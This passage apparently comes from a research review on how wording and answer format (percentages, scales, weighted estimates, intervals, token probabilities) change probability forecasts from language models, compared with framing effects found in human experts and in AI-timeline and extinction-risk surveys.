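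Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared asking a model related questions in separate chats with asking them all in one. They took ForecastBench questions, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and asked three models about related events. When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

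The experiment had only ten scenarios per rule, and it counted violations without measuring their size. A model that can see its earlier answers may also fit the later ones to the first, which would make them consistent but no more accurate. Asking the questions together does not help every system, either. In *Beyond Calibration*, Jev's answers hardly changed when the researchers sent all ten questions about a text in one request.

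In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about events defined from stock returns. Like Paleka and colleagues, they measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. That profit grew when the events had more logical links between them, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold.

There is little direct evidence on scope insensitivity. These tests catch a model that gives a shorter deadline a higher probability, but they miss one that lowers its forecast from 40% to 38% when the deadline is shortened and 12% would be right. Catching that would require asking about the same events with deadlines of, say, three, six and 12 months, and comparing the forecasts with how often the events had happened by each date. None of these studies did so.

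### When the question hides a condition

The same question can also have different scopes, depending on what the reader assumes. "How likely is a cyberattack on the hospital to expose patient records this year?" has at least two readings. If the chance of an attack is 10% and 40% of attacks expose records, the probability that an attack happens and exposes records is 4%, while the probability that records are exposed given an attack is 40%. If staff already know that intruders are inside the network, the second reading is the relevant one, and the probability may be higher than 40%.

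This happens easily. For example, Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if a federal government shutdown occurred between October 15 and December 31, 2025. A shutdown had begun on October 1 and was still going on when the researchers gathered evidence for the forecasts later that month. If "occurred" includes a shutdown already in progress, the condition was met and only the states' decisions were uncertain. If it means a new shutdown, the existing one would first have had to end. Unless the resolution criteria specify which meaning applies, two careful forecasters could give very different answers.

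Asking for the forecasts separately can expose the confusion, because under the conditional rule the probability of both events should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Paleka and colleagues score violations by comparing that product with the direct forecast for both events, as if the two were answers to paraphrases of the same question. A model that gave 10% to an attack, 40% to exposure given an attack, and 10% to both, rather than 4%, would score about 0.015, enough to count as a violation. Its forecast for both would leave out the chance that an attack exposes nothing.

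These checks are useful because conditional forecasts are slow to score. A question that begins "if there is an attack" resolves to neither Yes nor No when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack is 10%, it would take about 1,000 such questions to get 100 scores.

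## Does the form of the requested answer change the probability?

An analyst can keep the question and the evidence the same and change only the last line of the prompt, which tells the model what kind of answer to give. The table lists the main options for the OpenAI question, with invented answers that all express roughly the same judgement.

| Form | Example answer |
|---|---|
| One percentage | 20% |
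| Odds | 4 to 1 against |
| A coarse scale | 2 out of 10 |
| A phrase | "Unlikely" |
| Several weighted estimates | 10% (weight 0.2), 20% (weight 0.6), 30% (weight 0.2) |
| A full distribution | 20% before March 15, 30% between then and the end of 2026, 50% later or never |
| Quantiles | A 20% chance of a filing before March 15, 2026, and 50% before the end of the year |
| Token probabilities | "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 as the next word, and "No" has 0.8 |

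If a model had one settled probability for the event, switching between these forms would lose nothing except through rounding.

### Round numbers, scales and words

Models tend to repeat the same few percentages. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found heavy bunching of this kind. Rounding by itself does little harm to the Brier score. Rounding every forecast to the nearest ten points worsens the expected score by about 0.1²/12, or 0.0008, which is a fiftieth of the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters. The harm is greater at the ends of the scale, because a model that rounds 3% down to 0% gets an infinitely bad log score if the event happens.

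A coarse scale can also hide a change in a forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) asked models for a probability on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("extremely likely"). On that scale, news that should raise a forecast from 12% to 16% may leave the answer unchanged.

In Jhang's November 2026 study, answers were clearly less accurate when models used unfamiliar scales, such as 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, which a program then converted to percentages. Models sometimes give a number from the problem as their answer. When the problems contained percentages, the unfamiliar scales cut the share of answers that exactly matched one of them from 31% to 1 or 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points. When the problems gave counts, it rose by 8 to 12 points. After conversion to percentages, near-matches were about as common as before, so it is unclear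 whether the models had stopped copying.

An analyst who needs a number should ask for one, because a verbal answer requires translating a probability into words and back. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models for a word or phrase that describes a given number, and then for the number that the phrase represents. A model can fail to return the original number because it uses only a few distinct numbers, or because its two translations disagree. Models differed most from people on "possible", which strictly means only that the chance isn't zero.

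### Five weighted estimates

Asking for several estimates at once is meant to draw out the model's uncertainty. In Jhang's example, the prompt told GPT-6.1 Sol that Tomasz spends nearly every weekend hiking and keeps a list of the birds he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for one percentage, the model answered 2%. When asked for five, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted mean of 1.9%.

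The form hardly mattered there. *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026), which studied how an added sentence moves a model's probability for a statement about an everyday scene, made the same comparison with 13 models in 15 configurations. For seven of those configurations, the table shows the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) and how far the added sentence moved the probability in the expected direction.

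| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five weighted | Movement, one estimate | Change in movement with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 39% | 23% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32% | 23% | 28.3 | −3.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14% | 4% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
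| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 | −13.7 |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations, and the response to evidence shrank in 14 of them. The response grew slightly for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but that could be due to chance.

Averaging explains part of both results. If a model's main estimate (the one with the largest weight) is 98%, its other estimates can lie far below that but only slightly above it, so the mean comes out lower. After strong opposing evidence, the main estimate may be 5%, and the mean comes out higher. The two forecasts end up closer to the middle and to each other. Using the main estimate instead of the mean cut Qwen3 8B's loss of movement from 7.9 to 4.6 points and turned gpt-oss-120b's loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 1.7. The switch didn't help OLMo-2, whose main estimate moved by only about 5.5 points, so averaging can't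 be the whole explanation.

A larger share of the changes also went in the wrong direction. When asked for one estimate, Qwen3 8B often gave the same number before and after the added sentence. When asked for five, it nearly always changed its forecast, but the share of changes in the wrong direction rose from about 15% to between 24% and 34%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share rose from 7.9% to 11.7%.

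The scenes have no correct probability, so a smaller response could be better or worse. Extreme answers are a fault only when the outcome isn't nearly certain. Many of ForecastBench's market questions are close to certain, and a form that raised a correct forecast from 2% to 10% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.0064. In one case in Jhang's November study, the prompt reported that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers an average of 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points closer.

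Five estimates in one reply are also not equivalent to five separate forecasts, because the model writes each one with any earlier ones already in its context. When *Hearsay or Fact?* repeated the same prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed by an average of 2.3 points when it gave one estimate and 2.0 points when it gave five, so asking for five reduced sampling noise very little.

### Asking for weights and applying them

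The November study examined the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Four models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, were tested on textbook probability problems with exact answers. Some required Bayes' rule. For example, if 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the condition. In the framing problems, one wording gave the success rates of two groups and the other gave their failure rates, and both asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

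| Form of the answer | Error, Bayes problems | Error, framing problems | Gap between the success and failure wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| A written calculation, then one percentage | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights as well as estimates increased the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Jhang then re-averaged the estimates in the replies that included weights, this time weighting them equally. Each figure changed by less than 0.1 points. On the Bayes problems, the error was 10.51 with the original weights and 10.56 with equal weights.

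Asking for weights in the prompt can change every estimate the model writes, while reweighting the finished estimates changes only how they are averaged. The estimates were worse when the prompt asked for weights, and no choice of average fixed them. Comparing weighted and unweighted averages of the same replies would therefore have missed nearly all of the harm.

Weights are sometimes informative. In trial runs before Jhang's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error on similar problems was 0.88 points with its weights and 5.89 without them. GPT-6.1 Sol's was almost zero with them and 1.49 without. These models probably listed some poor alternatives and gave them little weight, so an analyst who has already asked for weights should use them.

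On the framing problems, the weighted form still had 5.8 points less error than a single percentage, but all of that gain came from Gemma 4. For the other three models, the weighted form raised the error by 2.8 points on average. Writing out the calculation worked far better and removed the framing effect.

Neither study used questions about real events. The October prompts describe everyday scenes with no correct probability, and the November problems can be solved with a short calculation. In a related test by Jhang, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had an average error below half a point in all four answer forms tested, so the form may matter little when the answer can be calculated. Most forecasts can't be calculated this way, and a form that helps with arithmetic may not improve them.

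### Intervals and distributions

An analyst can ask a model for an interval that should contain the true value of a quantity, such as next quarter's revenue, with a given probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If the model is well calibrated, its 95% intervals will have about 95% coverage.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of questions that ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The 99% intervals from three small commercial models contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, including intervals the researchers built from its token probabilities instead of asking the model for them.

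| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Raising the requested confidence level hardly changed how often the intervals covered the true value. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer a model gives reflects only a random slice of the possible outcomes. If that slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval will have 59% coverage (0.90 × 0.65), and a 99% interval will have 64%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to these figures. But the results would look much the same if the model simply wrote intervals of similar width regardless of the requested level.

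Larger models had the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

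More reasoning made the intervals wider but didn't significantly improve their coverage or the accuracy of the estimates. Widening an interval helps little when its centre is far off, as on a set of US health statistics where the models' median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%. Refusals complicate the comparison between effort levels, because some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the ones they answered tended to be easier. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of questions at low effort and answered all of them at high effort.

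The wording of the request may have contributed to the overconfidence. One prompt asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". A statistician might take that to mean the sampling error of a large survey, perhaps a point or two. The researchers wanted the model's own uncertainty about the figure. This ambiguity can't explain all of the overconfidence, because FermiEval's order-of-magnitude questions involve no survey. In both studies, adjusting the intervals using questions with known answers brought coverage close to the requested level.

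A full distribution gives a probability for every interval. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to describe their uncertainty about 178 statistics with a normal, lognormal or beta distribution. One prompt asked for the distribution's parameters. Another asked for five quantiles, the values that the truth should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. With o4-mini and GPT-4o, the choice of prompt had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. Asking for parameters can lead to mistakes with units, though. A lognormal distribution uses the logarithm of the median, so a model that writes 30 when it means $30 has described a median of about $10 trillion. The prompt included a warning about this mistake.

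The distributions were too narrow for company finance and health data, and too wide for jobs data. A model's stated uncertainty also only weakly predicted its error, which limits how useful any of these forms can be for deciding which forecasts to trust. Cooke's classical model scores experts on the quantiles they give, and the IDEA protocol has them give a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and a level of confidence.

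When an event has only a few possible outcomes, a full distribution is a list of their probabilities. On problems with three outcomes, Jhang found an average error of 8.7 points when the model had to make its probabilities add up to 100%. Dropping that requirement and rescaling the probabilities afterwards reduced the error to 7.4 points, a small improvement that was just significant (p = 0.04). Asking about each outcome in a separate call and then rescaling gave an error of 7.0 points, which was not significantly better than 7.4.

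### The probabilities of the answer tokens

An analyst can read a number from the model's next-token probabilities instead of asking for one. Some companies' APIs, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, show these probabilities for the most likely tokens. If the prompt allows only "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" looks like a forecast.

The probability a model assigns to an answer token may differ from its estimate of the event's probability. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), token probabilities can approximate how often the model would give each answer if someone repeated the same query many times. A model that always answers "No" to events with a 20% chance would give "Yes" a token probability near 0. A model asked for the percentage chance that a fair coin lands heads should write "50" with a token probability near 1. *Certain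 but not Probable?* (2025) studies this difference between certainty about the next token and the probability of an event.

*Evaluation Pitfalls* avoids the problem by asking for a percentage and then using the probabilities of its digits. If the tens digit is 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, it contributes 68 on average. If the units digit is 0 or 5 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it adds 1.5, so the result is 69.5% where the written answer might have been 70%. The result is approximate because the units digit's probabilities depend on which tens digit the model has written. In classification tasks, this method separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the written percentages did (by 0.9 points on the usual 100-point scale) and clearly better than the token probabilities of the answers themselves (by 4.7 points).

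The FermiEval results also mostly favour token probabilities, which gave GPT-4o-mini much better coverage, but partly by widening its intervals. On a score that penalises both width and misses, where lower is better, token probabilities did better at the 95% level (52.7 against 55.6) and at 99%, but worse at 90% (33.3 against 27.9). The negation test of Qwen3.8-27B in *Beyond Calibration* favoured written probabilities instead.

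In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) tested their company's forecasting system on real events. The system averages all the percentages that GPT-4o might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.186, better than the 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news and recalibrated its forecasts, and the test had only 72 events, so we can't tell from this result how much the token probabilities contributed.

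Token probabilities also become much less useful once a model reasons before it answers, because the probabilities of its final number don't reflect the numbers that other lines of reasoning would have led to. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation between the answers came from differences in the reasoning, which token probabilities from a single run don't capture.

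### Do the stated numbers match the model's choices?

If a model gives an event a 25% chance but turns down a bet that pays four to one, it is hard to know which answer to trust. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could explain both kinds of answer. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: diagnosing kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they made 16 separate requests, three for probability judgements in different forms and 13 for decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden "belief" number per case drives all 16 answers.

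For the strongest models, a hidden number fitted to some of their answers predicted their other answers with high accuracy. A single stated percentage recovered more than 90% of that predictive power. For weaker models, the hidden number predicted behavior less accurately, and a stated percentage recovered much less of its predictive power.

Some of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. For a threshold of 20%, the model was told to act if the event had at least a 20% chance, told that missing the event was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Weaker models applied different cut-offs in the three forms and often needed a higher probability before they would take the bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined closely. The betting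 prompts are the closest these studies come to asking for odds. In public surveys about rare events, asking for odds can produce very different answers from asking for percentages.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that models use in their choices but leave out of their stated probabilities. Four models judged 200 cases in each of four medical diagnosis tasks. They gave a probability in one chat and chose a diagnosis, or declined to make one, in another. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice improved predictions of the true diagnosis, which would not happen if the stated probability contained everything relevant. Adding the choice cut the prediction error by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

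That result can be explained without a hidden belief. The choice came from a separate run, so it works as a second noisy estimate of the same judgement, and two noisy estimates together predict better than one. Yamin and colleagues also tried telling the models, when asking for a probability, that the answer would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did between identical runs, while Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more.

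For strong models, a plain percentage captures most of what the other forms would reveal, although it still depends on the reasoning the model writes first. Agreement between a model's numbers and its choices doesn't show that either is accurate, since both can rest on the same mistake. The foundation that funds any project with at least a one-in-ten chance of success would do best to ask for the percentage and apply the threshold itself, because weaker models are prone to misapply it.

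## Do human experts show the same framing effects?

Psychologists found most of these effects in people decades before anyone tested language models for them. Many of their participants were students answering trivia questions, so the most relevant human results for forecasting come from doctors, AI researchers and other specialists making judgements in their own field.

### Anchoring in students, estate agents and judges

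In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the experiment that Valencia-Clavijo later adapted for models. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. They then asked them to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, which gives an anchoring index of 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

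Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in 1995 to put such results on a common scale. They asked one group of students to estimate 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers became the low and high anchors for other students, so the anchors were about equally extreme on every question. The average index was 0.49. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four of the questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, more than in the original study. The wide distance between the anchors (2,000 and 45,500 feet for Everest) helps to explain gaps of that size.

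Expertise reduces anchoring only a little. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents and business students inspect a real house and estimate its value, and varied the listing price in the information pack. The anchoring index was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students, although the agents denied that the listing price had influenced them. A listing price is some evidence of a house's value, so part of that movement may be reasonable. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) tested an anchor that gave no such evidence. They had 39 legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by rolling dice loaded to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, an index of 0.42, though this figure is imprecise with only 39 participants.

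Strong current models resist openly random numbers better than these professionals do. In Jhang's experiment, such numbers barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the questions were easy for them. When the same numbers came with a reliable source, the two models anchored about as strongly as the people in these studies.

### Doctors whose probabilities add up to 164%

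Tversky and Koehler tested support theory by asking students about causes of death in the United States. One group estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%.

Doctors' probability estimates also depend on how the possible outcomes are divided up. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) gave experienced physicians a patient's case and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: death during the hospital stay, death within a year of discharge, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. The researchers also gave hospital doctors a case of abdominal pain with a list of possible diagnoses. When the list named two diagnoses, the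 doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. When it named three more, those three and "none of the above" together got 69%.

Costello and Watts's noise model cannot easily produce the physicians' total of 164%. Under that model, the average estimates for four outcomes sum to 1 + 2d, where d is the chance of misreading a remembered case, so a total of 1.64 requires d to be 0.32. No average estimate could then fall below 32%, yet the physicians gave 14% and 26% to two of the outcomes.

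The model predicts people's estimates better for another rule. It predicts that their errors cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), so their average estimates should give zero, as probability theory requires. Costello and Watts asked people how likely events such as "cold and windy" were on a random day in Ireland, and the average sums were close to zero. So people's errors partly cancel in a large enough group.

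People trained in probability also show partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found it among members of a professional society of decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people. The analysts' judgements leaned towards splitting probability equally among the options the question listed, however many there were.

### The same extinction risk in percentages and in odds

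The largest framing effect in the forecasting literature comes from a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Its summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the median chance of extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters and 2% for the graduates.

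The researchers then gave members of the same public sample a different form. It listed ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in X in "1 in X" for each event.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
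| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The new form changed both the unit and the list of examples, and the respondents had already answered once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of odds. The unit probably had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less likely than "1 in 20", so someone trying to express a small risk would tend to give a higher probability in percentages. People also seldom answer below 1% when using percentages.

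The list of examples seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024). When the researchers cut the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say the risk was very low. He also recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

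Neither median is a reliable measure of what the public believes. The percentage form makes small risks hard to express, and the list draws answers towards its lower end. Nobody can score the answers until 2100 at the earliest, and nobody could score them if humanity went extinct.

### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned them to one of two question formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each one, estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive by each.

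The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked for a number of years expected a 50% chance of reaching it within 17 years. Those asked for probabilities gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found the same kind of gap.

If the chance of arrival were constant from year to year, the two medians would imply these probabilities:

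| Years from the survey | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 18% |
| 20 | 56% | 33% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% |

The form of the question therefore moved the 20-year forecast by more than 20 points, far more than paraphrasing does in most model experiments. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give them equal weight. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and members of the public, also used both forms, giving each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities.

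Events since 2023 offer a little evidence about which form is more accurate. The survey's combined forecast from the two forms gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Problem, within 27 years. AI solved one in 2026. Asking for years produces earlier dates, so that form was probably closer on this milestone. But testing on a milestone that arrived early favors the form that gives earlier dates, and others on the list may arrive late.

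A second comparison produced an even larger gap. Some researchers got the question about all tasks, and others were asked when "all occupations" would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

| Survey | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
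| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and can't explain it. The two questions weren't perfectly matched. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give a later date. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) adds that some respondents may have pictured workers actually being replaced, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

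The headline date therefore depends on which answers an analyst uses. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the often-quoted 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still treats the survey behind these dates as the latest large expert survey.

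AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey also gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The median was 10% for the version about humans failing to control AI and 5% for the version about AI advances in general. The first event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The specific wording may have brought a vivid possibility to mind, as support theory predicts.

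### A question that experts misread

Experts can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Its experts take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

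One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In fact, it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened.

The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" are different quantities. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 29%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply only an 11% chance of rapid progress. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is the average, 29%, under squared error, which the institute uses, but would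 be 15% under absolute error.

Readers on an online forum noticed the mismatch, and one superforecaster who had taken part admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design by saying that it can score a forecast of the panel's verdict in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers can't show what experts believe about AI, since nobody knows how many answered the easier question instead.

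The scenarios also raise a partition problem because they included no option for progress below "slow". The slow scenario had robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes, and an expert who expected less progress still had to count it as "slow". The instructions asked for the best match, so a careful reader could answer consistently, but a fourth option might have changed how people spread their probabilities over the other three.

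### What people think the words mean

Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, tested wording and answer format separately in a representative online survey of German consumers. She randomly divided them into four groups. Two groups answered a question about "the inflation rate" over the next 12 months, and two about changes in "prices in general". Within each pair, one group assigned probabilities to a set of ranges, and the other gave only a minimum, maximum and most likely value.

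The simpler format raised average expected inflation by more than one percentage point and lowered each person's measured uncertainty by 0.6 to 1 point. The ranges may explain part of this. The New York Federal Reserve's version of the question, which set the pattern for such surveys, uses ranges that run symmetrically from 12% deflation to 12% inflation. This may lead respondents to think that values near zero are normal. Pavlova also cites experiments by Becker and colleagues in which households assigned more probability to a span of values when the form divided it into more ranges.

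Wording also affected consumers' forecasts, which were lower and clustered more closely around 2% when the question used the phrase "inflation rate". Many respondents thought mainly of particular prices such as food and gas under either wording, and only about a quarter of those who read "inflation rate" were thinking of inflation in the broad sense. Some of the apparent framing effect therefore comes from people answering different questions from the one they were asked.

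Framing effects can come from sensible readings of the wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem, a disease will kill 600 people. Most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same average result, but most chose the gamble when the programme was described as one in which 400 would die. The two descriptions are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200. If readers take it as "at least 200", the programme sounds better in the first description. In an experiment published in 2014, David Mandel found the framing effect among people who read the numbers as minimums and none among those who read them as exact.

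*When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) extended this to forecasts. Participants were told that half of 1,000 threatened civilians would probably survive, or that half would probably die, and were asked for the exact number. As the "at least" reading predicts, people expected more survivors in the first case, and the pattern reversed when the forecast called the outcome unlikely. Participants who read "half" this way scored higher on numeracy, so carelessness doesn't explain the effect. It is likewise normal for a forecaster to read "revenue will reach $10 billion" as a minimum, and differently worded versions of the question are equivalent only if the resolution criteria are precise.

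### Giving people and models the same instructions

The studies so far gave people and models different questions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave both the same instructions and varied those instructions in the same ways. The tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it expresses, so this is evidence about judgement in general rather than forecasting. Five open models (7 to 70 billion parameters, for those whose names give a size) answered each prompt 100 times per text. For a sample of the texts, ten people answered each version of the prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

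The researchers measured how far each change shifted the distribution of answers from the original, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. The table shows results for the offensiveness ratings, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the instructions | Models | People | Significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a conjunction | 0.06 | 0.31 | No |
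| Ask for care | 0.09 | 0.30 | No |
| Misspell the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
| Capitalise the labels | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| Reverse the order of the labels | 0.27 | 0.32 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Define the task and the labels | 0.27 | 0.33 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Ask for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Change the number of labels | 0.47 | 0.35 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

People look more sensitive on average, but most of their measured sensitivity is noise. With only ten answers per text, two estimated distributions differ even when nothing has changed. Swapping a conjunction should hardly matter, yet it produced a difference of 0.31 in people, so only the small excess above about 0.3 can be due to the instructions.

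Li and colleagues conclude that people resist typing errors and reversed labels better than models do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reversing the labels changed people's offensiveness ratings significantly, and misspelled labels changed their emotion judgements (p < 0.01). The high noise floor would also hide a real effect of the instructions on people. The significance tests are less reliable because they treat every answer as independent, although each person judged about 20 texts. The clearest finding is that changing the set of labels affected both people and models the most. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms had the largest effect on people in that task (0.44) and on the models (0.35 to 0.48).

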